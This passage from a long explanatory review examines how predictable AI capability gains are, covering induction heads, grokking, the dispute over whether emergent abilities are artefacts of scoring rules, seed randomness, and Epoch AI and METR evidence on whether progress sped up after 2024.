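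Progress on individual tasks is much harder to predict. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* tried to forecast improvements task by task and found that a recent gain on a task gave no information about how much the next model would gain on it. Measurement error may explain some of this. If the middle model of three scores too high on a task by chance, the first gain will look too large and the second too small. Random errors therefore push successive gains in opposite directions, which can hide a real trend. A forecaster who has only those scores will be surprised whether or not measurement error is the cause.

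### Induction heads

Researchers can observe abrupt changes more closely within a single training run. The best-known case is the formation of induction heads, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) studied in 34 models.

An attention head is a part of the network that compares the current token with earlier ones and copies information from those that match. An induction head uses this to continue patterns that have already occurred in the text. Suppose that a document mentions Marta Kowalczyk, and that "Marta" has just appeared again. Treating each name as one token, the process works like this:

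1. In one layer of the network, a head attaches to every token a record of the token before it. "Kowalczyk" now carries the record "comes after Marta".
2. In a later layer, the induction head takes the current token, "Marta", and searches the text for a token with the record "comes after Marta".
3. It finds "Kowalczyk" and makes that token more likely to come next.

This works even on random sequences the model has never seen, so it is a general procedure rather than a memorised list. It normally requires at least two layers, because the search uses records that an earlier layer made.

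Olsson and colleagues measured how much models benefit from more preceding text by comparing the loss on the 50th token of a passage with the loss on the 500th. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15. Between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it rose abruptly to about 0.4 and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the change caused a visible bump in the loss curve. Models with only one layer didn't form induction heads or show the bump.

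The models became much better at completing "Dursleys" in the opening of a Harry Potter novel, where the name had already appeared several times. They became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" up to that point in the text.

Two experiments suggest that induction heads cause the improvement. When Olsson and colleagues altered the network so that a single layer could form these heads, one-layer models improved abruptly too, and deeper models did so earlier than before. Removing the heads from small models made only of attention layers eliminated almost all of the benefit of longer text. For large models the evidence is mostly correlational, and for some of them the researchers had only 15 snapshots of the whole training run.

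More recent work has reproduced the change in simpler settings. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), small models had to label an item correctly after seeing labelled examples. At first they guessed between the two labels they had been shown. Then, as induction heads formed, the loss suddenly fell to nearly zero and accuracy reached 99.99%. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a network whose training can be tracked with 19 numbers, three of which make up the induction head. When the researchers let only those three change, the head formed in much the same way, but slightly sooner.

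This suggests that the effect of an induction head can appear suddenly, even while its parts grow steadily, because the parts are of little use without each other. If the effect is the product of the strengths of three parts, it reaches 0.1% of its full size when each part is at 10% strength, 12.5% when each is at 50%, and 73% when each is at 90%.

### Grokking

Networks can also keep making the same mistakes long after they seem to have finished learning. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network with about 400,000 parameters to do division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the inputs didn't indicate that 12 comes after 11. They trained the network on half of the possible equations and tested it on the other half.

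The network had learned nearly all of the training equations within 1,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of its parameters. But it had only memorised them, and its answers to equations it hadn't trained on were hardly better than guesses until about 100,000 steps. By about a million steps, it got nearly all of those right too. Power and colleagues called this late improvement grokking.

Grokking shows that a flat score doesn't prove that a network has stopped learning. The striking part of the result is the delay before the score rises. How sudden the rise looks depends on the chart. Power and colleagues used a logarithmic axis, on which the distance from 100,000 to a million steps is the same as from 1,000 to 10,000. On an ordinary axis, the rise could take up as much as nine-tenths of the training run.

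The researchers also chose conditions that made the delay long. They left out weight decay, a standard technique that keeps parameters small. With it, the network learned general rules from less data. The long delay typically appeared when there was barely enough training data for the network to find the rule. With more data, scores on the training and test equations rose more or less together. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules too, but the effect was weaker and required a somewhat unusual set-up.

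### What the small cases say about frontier models

These experiments show that a network can acquire a new ability abruptly while its developers change nothing about the training. With grokking, the usual measure of progress did not predict the improvement, because accuracy on the training equations had been almost perfect for 99% of the time before the improvement began.

Sudden changes during training, such as grokking and the formation of induction heads, are much weaker evidence of jumps between one frontier model and the next. Induction heads form in the first 1% or 2% of a large model's training, and at about the same point in models of many sizes, so every finished model already has them. A change like this could cause a jump between releases only if it happened at a stage the older model never reached. Grokking depends on training repeatedly on a small dataset, while pretraining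 uses trillions of tokens and repeats most of them rarely, if at all. Induction heads are also unusual in affecting so much of a model's output. Olsson and colleagues note that most of the abilities people find interesting, such as arithmetic, would make only a microscopic difference to the loss curve.

### Big models and new methods arrive all at once

Progress can jump without a threshold inside the network if the inputs increase in large steps. When Yudkowsky asked how to measure the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, Christiano pointed out that OpenAI had spent about 100 times as much on GPT-3.

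Gradualists don't count this as a discontinuity if the spending was on trend. If compute normally grows fourfold a year, a 32-fold increase takes two and a half years, so a model that uses 32 times as much compute as the last one and arrives after only a year is 18 months ahead of trend. Christiano expected such leaps in spending to become harder as the totals grew, but said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the industry went from spending $100 billion on research in its entire history to spending $1 trillion in a single year.

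A new method can also improve capability in one step. Yudkowsky's example was a system that doesn't work until someone tells its makers about a trick for stabilising training. Christiano agreed that this happens to individual projects all the time, but thought it rarely happens to the best system in the world, whose makers have already used the easy tricks. He guessed that switching to the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, helped only about as much as tripling the compute for a well-tuned version of the design it replaced. With compute growing fourfold a year, that is less than ten months of progress. Reasoning models are the most important recent candidate for a larger step.

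In 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist used the argument from inputs to reinterpret charts that Anthropic had published about its staff's productivity with Claude. Output rose so much with Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic announced in April, that earlier changes looked tiny. Nostalgebraist thought Anthropic was suggesting an exponential feedback loop, in which better models write code faster, which helps to produce still better models. Nostalgebraist argued that the charts looked more like a single step between two plateaus, probably because Mythos had used much more training compute, and that writing code faster doesn't make data centres open any sooner. The gradual part of the rise could come from people learning to use the new model and from the averaging used to draw the curves.

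The explanation depends on a guess about how much compute Mythos used. Another commenter objected that code can partly replace compute, because better algorithms had been cutting the compute needed for a given result roughly tenfold a year, although testing them also takes compute. If nostalgebraist is right, productivity should level off until another much larger model arrives, while a strong feedback loop would keep it rising in the meantime.

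## Whether sudden new abilities are a product of how tests are scored

Most of the evidence that language models gain skills suddenly as they grow comes from benchmark scores. A score depends on both the model and the scoring rule, so a strict rule can produce a jump even if the model improves gradually. Since 2023, researchers have disputed how many of the reported jumps this explains.

### Abilities that appeared with scale

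Many of the reported cases come from BIG-bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, 450 researchers compiled its 204 tasks. Larger models did steadily better on most of them, but on others the score stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then jumped.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases like these from several model families. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them from the smaller models. Most of their cases used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and the model gets no extra training on the task.

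One BIG-bench task tests three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 operations of training compute. LaMDA, a family of models from Google, needed 68 billion parameters and about five times as much compute. On the MMLU exam questions, a version of Chinchilla with about 7 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while the full model did far better. Gopher showed the same pattern. However, compute rose 43-fold between Gopher's two largest versions and 66-fold between Chinchilla's, so nobody saw how scores changed in between.

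Test scores that stay flat as models grow can be misleading. In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Its developers suspected that the network's design or its training objective was the cause, and proposed training a similarly large model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a conventional design and about eight times GPT-3's compute.

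Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. Scores rose smoothly with scale on 58 tasks, and no model beat chance on 45. They classed 67 as emergent, including 42 where the ability appeared only with PaLM. The other 40 fitted none of these groups, mostly because models beat chance but their scores were unrelated to model size. Two of the researchers decided together what counted as "near-random", so another pair might have reached somewhat different numbers. The emergent tasks had little in common, and fewer of them involved arithmetic and mathematics than the researchers expected.

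### How a strict rule turns a slope into a cliff

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the marking. Suppose that the correct answer is L tokens long and that a model gets each token right with probability p. Under exact-match marking, the model earns a point only if every token is right. If the errors are independent of each other,

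exact-match accuracy ≈ p^L

For an answer of 100 tokens, this gives:

| Probability that each token is right (p) | Average number of wrong tokens | Probability that all 100 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 0.98 | 2 | 13% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.995 | 0.5 | 61% |

Each row has roughly half as many errors as the one before. The first halving doesn't visibly change exact-match accuracy, but the last two raise it from 13% to 61%. The average number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p), falls steadily. To measure this on real answers, Schaeffer and colleagues used token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer.

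The formula connects easily with scaling laws. Because loss is the negative logarithm of p, p = e^(−loss) and

accuracy ≈ e^(−L × loss)

The loss can fall smoothly while accuracy stays close to zero, as long as L × loss is large, where L is the answer's length in tokens. The logarithm of accuracy is proportional to the loss, so it rises smoothly as the loss falls. This may be why OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming results used the logarithm of the pass rate.

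If the loss follows a power law, a longer answer shifts the whole accuracy curve towards larger models without making its rise steeper on a logarithmic axis. This fits the GPT-3 results in Wei and colleagues' list, where three-digit sums emerged at 13 billion parameters and four- or five-digit sums at 175 billion.

Multiple-choice tests hide progress in a different way. They usually give a point if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability, and nothing otherwise. On a question with two options, a model that raises its probability for the correct one from 45% to 49% still scores zero, but going from 49% to 51% earns the full point. The Brier score, here the squared difference between that probability and 1, would fall only from 0.30 to 0.26 and then to 0.24. *From Approximation to Emergence* expresses the general case as the probability that a continuous score exceeds a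 threshold. On a test with thousands of questions, the total jumps only if many questions cross their thresholds at about the same scale. If the questions vary widely in difficulty, the total climbs gradually even with all-or-nothing scoring.

Schaeffer and colleagues named two further causes of apparent jumps. One is a test with too few questions. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, so it looks completely incapable. The other is a shortage of large models, which can make a steep but continuous improvement between two model sizes look like a sudden one.

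### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four versions of GPT-3, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When the correct answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy showed the familiar jump as the models got larger, while token edit distance, calculated from the same answers, improved steadily. The researchers then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model got more answers exactly right than expected by chance.

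Outsiders could not access most of the other models with emergent abilities, so the researchers reanalysed published BIG-bench results. At most five of 39 metrics showed possible emergent abilities. Exact match and the usual multiple-choice rule accounted for more than 92% of the cases in a hand-labelled list. This percentage is informative because BIG-bench often applies several metrics to the same task, and the others generally showed no jump. LaMDA's answers were available, and its jumps disappeared when the researchers replaced the multiple-choice rule with the Brier score.

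BIG-bench has more than 200 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, or some 80,000 possible combinations. Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that a few of these might show a jump by chance.

They also created jumps on purpose in image recognition, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. Small networks learned to compress and reconstruct pictures, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the pictures whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct pictures seemed to appear suddenly. Other networks got steadily better at classifying handwritten characters as they grew, but the improvement looked sudden when the researchers gave credit only for getting several characters in a row right.

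This proves that a marking rule can create a jump, but not that it created every jump in the literature. The paper states that only some of the claimed abilities appear to be mirages. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, attributing the mirage entirely to the choice of metric.

### Objections to the mirage argument

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, question whether token edit distance measures arithmetic ability. If a model gives the sum of 4237 and 5487 as 2724 instead of 9724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the results of the larger tests on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from 10% to nearly 100% looks like a modest step. The extra questions in these tests showed that small models had some ability, but a user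 would still have noticed a large improvement in the largest model.

For part of the BIG-bench analysis, Schaeffer and colleagues used an "emergence score", which divides the difference between the best and worst results by a typical step between neighbouring models. Berti and colleagues say only scores above 100 counted as emergent in that analysis. They calculate that four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get just 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. They add that switching to the Brier score removed the jump on only three LaMDA tasks.

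Wei and colleagues had already examined the effect of scoring rules. On six BIG-bench tasks, LaMDA's loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose accuracy stayed near chance, which supports the mirage argument. But on the three tasks where the model wrote out its answer, the loss curve also bent at the scale where accuracy rose sharply. They also found jumps with metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU, which compares short sequences of words with those in a reference answer. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that BLEU is a harsh metric too, because an answer that shares no sequence of four words with the reference scores zero, even if many single words match.

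The p^L formula also doesn't explain how fast models improve. Ganguli and colleagues reported that accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% with 13 billion parameters to 80% with 175 billion. If accuracy is e^(−L × loss), the loss on these answers must have fallen by a factor of about 11, whatever their length. Kaplan and colleagues' formula predicts that the same increase in size lowers the loss on ordinary text by about 18%. The marking rule can explain why accuracy was flat at first, but the larger model had also improved far more at addition than at predicting text in general.

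### Jumps that smoother metrics do not remove

Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that some jumps remain when a task takes a single step or the metric is continuous. Du, Zeng and colleagues ran the best-known test of this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, saved copies throughout training, tested them on twelve tasks, and plotted the results against pretraining loss instead of model size.

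Models with the same loss performed about equally well, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On four of the tasks (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K arithmetic problems), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, and then rose. For the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the Brier score and the probability the models assigned to the correct option, and the threshold appeared on these measures too.

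Under this new meaning of "emergent", a small model can also acquire the ability if it trains for long enough to reach the necessary loss. The threshold is the loss at which scores start to rise above chance, whether they then rise suddenly or at a moderate rate. Simple extrapolation still fails, because models with a loss above the threshold all look equally incapable. Loss and ability matched in models that shared the same training text, the same way of dividing text into tokens and the same network design. Berti and colleagues cite later work by Elhady and others in which two models with the same average loss differed greatly on tasks unlike their training data.

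A more controlled experiment suggests one cause of such thresholds. As Berti and colleagues describe it, Gu and others (2025) mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text and checked how many of the facts a model remembered. Below a critical share of biographies, the model learned almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. Model size had a similar threshold. Both thresholds appeared in the loss on held-out text, a continuous measure. Gu and others explain this by treating the model as a learner that uses its limited capacity where it reduces the loss most. On this account, the model doesn't store rare facts until it is large enough, or the facts are common enough, that storing them reduces the loss more than using the capacity elsewhere.

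### What a large sample of models shows

One family of models usually offers only three to five sizes, too few to distinguish a cliff from a steep hill. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, got around this by combining about 100 public models from many developers. The difficulty is that a given amount of compute produces better models in some families than in others. They therefore estimated a few general capabilities from each model's scores on standard benchmarks and used those in place of compute:

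S ≈ θ log C + ν

E ≈ σ(βS + α)

S is the model's general capabilities, C is its training compute and E is its error rate on the task. The values of θ and ν differ between families, while β and α differ between tasks. σ is the S-shaped curve, as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. In 77 models from 21 families, a single underlying capability explained nearly 80% of the variation in benchmark scores, and three explained about 97%. Within each family, the main capability rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute.

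With this many points on the chart, several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve. Results from models weaker than Llama-2 7B, a small open model from Meta, were enough for Ruan and colleagues to predict where some of these abilities would rise. An ability can therefore seem to appear suddenly within one model family and still be predictable. But the method needs the weak models to show some progress, because if they all scored exactly at chance, S-shaped curves with very different turning points would fit them equally well.

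Sun and Wang (2025), whose study Berti and colleagues summarise, used far larger samples. They analysed 1,186 models on six common benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and 4,569 models on six harder ones, including graduate-level science questions. They found no sharp transition on any of the twelve as models grew. Scores rose and fell in waves, and the gains became unpredictable beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier tests and about 84 billion on the harder ones. The largest models did worse on three of the harder tests.

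This is strong evidence against a fixed size at which all models acquire a skill, but weaker evidence against a threshold within any one family. The study fitted smooth curves, which can be steep but cannot include a sudden jump. Also, if each family has its own threshold, averaging over thousands of models will make the change look gradual.

The scale at which an ability appears varies between models. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suspected that better training data and small differences in design explained PaLM's advantage. They also warned that these thresholds are not permanent. In their example, fine-tuning models to follow instructions at first helped only those with about 68 billion parameters or more, but other researchers soon got a similar effect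 with 11 billion.

### Luck in training

Random seeds may explain why ability can jump in individual models but not in the average over many models. Every training run starts from a seed, which determines the initial values of the parameters, among other things, and developers usually treat its effect as minor. According to Berti and colleagues, Zhao and others (2026) trained small networks of several sizes on counting and on a form of addition, with 200 to 250 networks at each size that differed only in their seed. Near the size where the ability appeared, some networks had learned the task, others had failed, and few were in between. The share that succeeded grew smoothly with size.

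For example, suppose that failed training runs score 25% and successful ones 65%, and that the probability of success is 10%, 35%, 65% and 90% at four increasing model sizes. Averaged over many runs, the scores rise gradually, from 29% to 39%, 51% and 61%. A developer who trains one model at each size has about a one-in-three chance of getting 25%, 25%, 65% and 65%, which looks like an emergent ability. Other sets of results would look smooth, or would show a larger model doing worse than a smaller one.

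Zhao and others also reset the last layers of two small Qwen models and trained each with 80 different seeds on a mix of web text and exam questions. The results on MMLU again fell into separate clusters, even when measured by the loss on each token. Sometimes this continuous measure revealed a cluster of poor runs that accuracy did not show.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) confirms the effect of seeds in Pythia, a family of open language models, and adds that the point in training at which an ability appears is also random. The study measured the probability that models gave to the correct token, so strict marking cannot be the cause. It also traced the abilities to particular parts of the network. Intervening on a small set of attention heads could bring out an ability in a model that had not yet developed it. This resembles the formation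 of induction heads, except that the timing differs between runs.

Most of these networks are tiny by current standards, and nobody has trained hundreds of copies of a frontier model to see whether their abilities vary in the same way. If they do, a developer that can afford only one full-sized run sees just one of many possible outcomes. Forecasters could then estimate only the odds that the next model will have a certain skill.

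### When the task itself is all or nothing

Jason Wei has defended the original reports by arguing that only the right answer matters in arithmetic, according to Quanta Magazine. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the three researchers behind the mirage argument, thinks it is unreasonable to treat all wrong answers alike. For 100 plus 278, he considers 376 a much better answer than −9.34.

Which of them is right depends on what the measurement is for. Koyejo's view makes sense for someone who wants to know whether a model is learning to add, because a near miss such as 376 shows that it has learned something. But an accountant can't use a total that is wrong by two, and a program with one wrong character may not run. Exact match reflects what such tasks require. In translation, by contrast, a text with one clumsy word is almost as good as a perfect one, so exact match would be an arbitrary choice and any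 jump it produced would be an artefact of the scoring.

Long tasks are the most important case. If a job has 100 steps, a model completes each with probability p, and one failure ruins the whole job, then the probability of finishing is p^100. When p rises from 0.98 to 0.995, the success rate rises from 13% to 61%, and the user really does get a far more useful system. The number of steps a model can complete half the time is ln 2 / (−ln p), which is 34 steps at 0.98, 69 at 0.99 and 138 at 0.995. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of job the model can manage, so if the error rate halved at regular intervals, something like METR's time horizon would grow exponentially. Real jobs are more forgiving than the formula, because a model that notices its mistakes can correct them.

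In such cases the gain is both sudden and predictable, as long as somebody has measured p. Schaeffer and colleagues advise forecasters to use continuous metrics, or to include enough questions in strict tests to detect very low success rates. This is hard to do for a job that no current model can finish, because the forecaster must first know what the steps are and which of them will fail. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected that the mirage paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show a jump, or when. She argued that the abilities remain unpredictable in that sense.

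### Which kinds of emergence survive

Schaeffer and colleagues describe emergent abilities as sharp and unpredictable. Keeping these two properties separate makes much of the argument easier to follow.

Jumps that depend on an arbitrary scoring rule, a small test or a wide gap between model sizes disappear with better measurement. They probably make up a good part of the cases collected in 2022. Nobody can say how large a part, because outside researchers never had access to the models behind many of those cases.

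Abilities that require a long series of correct steps improve sharply in a way that matters to users, but the improvement is largely predictable from the error rate on each step. The thresholds that Du and colleagues found are harder to foresee. They still appear when the metric is changed, and they can't be located from the performance of weaker models, though a forecaster who has located a threshold once can expect other models of the same kind to cross it at the same loss. Jumps that depend on the random seed are the least predictable, because even a perfect record of smaller models would give only the probability of a jump.

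The strong version of the mirage argument, that all emergence comes from the choice of metric, is therefore wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, reaches a similar conclusion. It attributes some reported cases to the metric, but notes that researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and inside networks during training. The idea that each skill switches on at a fixed model size has not held up either.

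Some scientists think that benchmark curves cannot settle the question. Berti and colleagues report that Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) would call an ability emergent only if the network has developed a simpler internal mechanism that explains the behaviour without reference to the network's individual parameters. By that standard, a sudden jump in scores is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Researchers have found such mechanisms for a handful of abilities, but Berti and colleagues note that most of the 137 in Wei's catalogue remain untested.

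## Whether progress sped up in 2024, and whether the measures can show it

When progress is plotted against time rather than model size, the main claim is that the best models have improved about twice as fast since 2024 as they did before. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, which would be an obvious explanation for a speedup. Testing the claim requires enough data to distinguish a change in the trend from noise, and a measure whose units stay the same size from one year to the next. The data are thin but fairly consistent, and finding a suitable measure is the harder problem.

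### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

The most careful test so far is a study Epoch AI published in April 2026. It used four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, a mathematics index, and a measure based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI built the last two itself. The mathematics index combined FrontierMath, mock competition papers and other tests.

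The researchers then fitted eight curves to each measure, where y is the measure and t is the time in years since the first model:

| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Two constant rates, with a possible step between them |
| Piecewise line | A line with at most one bend, placed where the data suggest | Constant, or changing once |
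| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but less and less quickly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

Because the METR series is already a logarithm, a straight line there means steady exponential growth in the horizon itself.

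A curve with more parameters will nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. For the ECI, the researchers first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far it missed the later ones. They then added the next model and repeated this. They had decided in advance to rank the curves by their errors over the following six months. To check how robust each ranking was, they removed one data point at a time (or a tenth of the days, for daily data) and saw whether a different curve ranked first. They describe this check as approximate, not a formal statistical test.

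They also prepared the data in four ways. One used only models that beat every earlier release, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third and fourth gave a value for every day, one by carrying the best score forward until a better model appeared and the other by drawing a straight line between record-holders. The last method guards against mistaking a burst of releases for faster improvement. The main conclusions were the same in all four versions.

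On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On each measure, however, several of the curves that steepen over time did about as well. The study is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but it doesn't show whether the rate changed once or kept rising. Forecasts depend heavily on which is right, because two straight lines imply that the faster rate will continue, while a hyperbola implies that progress will soon be much faster still.

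WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could easily go undetected.

The three measures on which progress sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Both fields suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check answers automatically, and AI companies have deliberately worked on them. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

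### How large the step and the change of slope were

Epoch AI later updated the ECI part of the analysis with data up to 1 September 2026. The record score among reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

The two trend lines also give an estimate of the size of the jump. On 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the non-reasoning line stood at about 132.6 and the reasoning line at 137.3. The gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. By 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the reasoning line had reached 162.0. The non-reasoning line, extended to that date, would have reached about 143.7. If the measurements are right, fewer than five of the 18 points between them come from the original jump, and the rest come from the steeper slope.

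Since September 2024, the record has closely followed a straight line. All 13 record-setting reasoning models lie within about two points of it, and the latest ones don't rise increasingly far above it, as they would if progress were still accelerating strongly.

The timing fits the reasoning-model explanation less neatly. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, fitted two connected straight lines to data from 17 record-holding models from December 2021 to December 2025. The best fit put the bend on 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview, with the slope rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% intervals were March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the bend and 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up. In 90% of resampled datasets, the bent line scored better than a single straight line on a measure that penalises extra parameters, but the analysis did not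 compare it with a smooth exponential.

If there really was a step in September 2024, forcing the lines to meet may have put the bend too early, because a fit that cannot jump has to start climbing beforehand. But the non-reasoning models also seem to have sped up. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, their record rose from 126.2 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130.0 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, about 3 points a year. It then reached 137.6 with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, about 11 points a year. The average of 6 points a year hides this change. These rates deserve little weight because GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points in either direction, but they suggest that reasoning models were not the only cause of the speedup. Epoch AI notes that companies were also using more reinforcement learning in general, and more computing power to run models, during the same months.

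### METR's doubling times

METR's horizons point in the same direction, but the size of the speed-up depends on the tasks and the starting date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the original suite from 170 to 228 tasks and gave these doubling times, in days, with 95% intervals where METR reported them:

| Models included | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 195.8 (162–223) | 196.5 |
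| 2023 onwards | 165.3 (129–211) | 130.8 (107–161) |
| 2024 onwards | 108.9 | 88.6 |

A doubling time of 196.5 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year. At 88.6 days, the factor is 17.

METR tested only 14 of its 33 models on the new suite, so the long-run figure in the right-hand column still uses old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Changing the tasks, with no change in any model, made measured progress since 2023 about 20% faster. The new tasks lowered the horizons of older models (two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%) and raised those of newer ones (GPT-5 by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%). METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

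The starting date matters because progress was slow in 2023, so a trend that begins in 2024 starts at the end of a lull. On the original suite, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 6.6 minutes for GPT-4 Turbo thirteen months later. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the horizon doubled about every 171 days on the original suite and every 151 on the new one. Some of the rapid growth from 2024 on may therefore have made up for the slow year before it.

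In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the old method included a penalty that made every curve a little too shallow, which exaggerated growth by lowering the horizons of weak models and raising those of strong ones. The effect on the trend was small, since cutting a recent model's horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling from the six and a half between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. According to Dror Poleg's *Old/New*, a site that charts METR's data, a later results file with models up to April 2026 gave doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 since 2023.

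Other choices affect the estimates for the newest models more. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR found that reasonable alternatives to its S-shaped curve could lower the estimated time horizon by up to 35%. Leaving out publicly available tasks lowered it by 40%, from 12 hours to just over 7. The figures for how long people take on the tasks are also noisy. METR's staff estimated most of the long ones, and about one estimate in five is off by a factor of more than four. METR guesses that correcting for this noise might reduce the best models' horizons by around 30%, but thinks anything from no change to a 60% cut is possible.

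Most of these changes would make recent progress look slower, but none alone would remove the speed-up. Even a 40% cut removes only about three-quarters of a doubling, out of more than seven since GPT-4. To remove the speed-up, the errors would have to be systematic and differ between the tasks that older models were just learning to do and those that newer models were just learning to do.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis on LessWrong, was an attempt to address some of these problems. METR's formula treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. The reanalysis gave each task its own difficulty and its own discrimination, which is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Task length was only a rough guide to difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for the models as an average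 task 4.7 times as long.

The reanalysis then compared four paths for ability over time: a straight line, two curves that steepen and one that levels off. All four fitted the newer METR data, which ran to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. This supports Epoch AI's conclusion that the data are not enough to determine the exact shape of the acceleration.

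### A scale without equal units

These comparisons all assume that a point on the ECI, or a doubling of the horizon, represents the same amount of progress wherever it occurs. Gregory Lewis's *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects this assumption. Lewis accepts that the measures usually rank models correctly, but he argues that AI capability has no interval scale, which one would need in order to say that progress sped up.

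Lewis starts with the two best-known charts, which look completely different. The ECI has risen in a fairly straight line since late 2024, while the time horizon curves steeply upwards on a linear axis. He says they show essentially the same picture, because the ECI behaves roughly like the logarithm of the time horizon. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, for example, the ECI rose from 150 to 155, which looks like a modest improvement, while the time horizon rose from 293 to 719 minutes, which looks like an enormous one.

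The reason lies in METR's task suite. Suppose its task lengths were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours, a range of 16.7 doublings. A model's score would roughly equal the share of tasks shorter than its horizon, so each doubling of the horizon would add 100 ÷ 16.7, or about 6 percentage points. Lewis found about the same figure in the real results. On the original suite, for example, GPT-5 scored 70% with a horizon of 137 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75% with a horizon of 289 minutes. An 18-point gain in a year would therefore mean three doublings, or an eightfold increase in the horizon.

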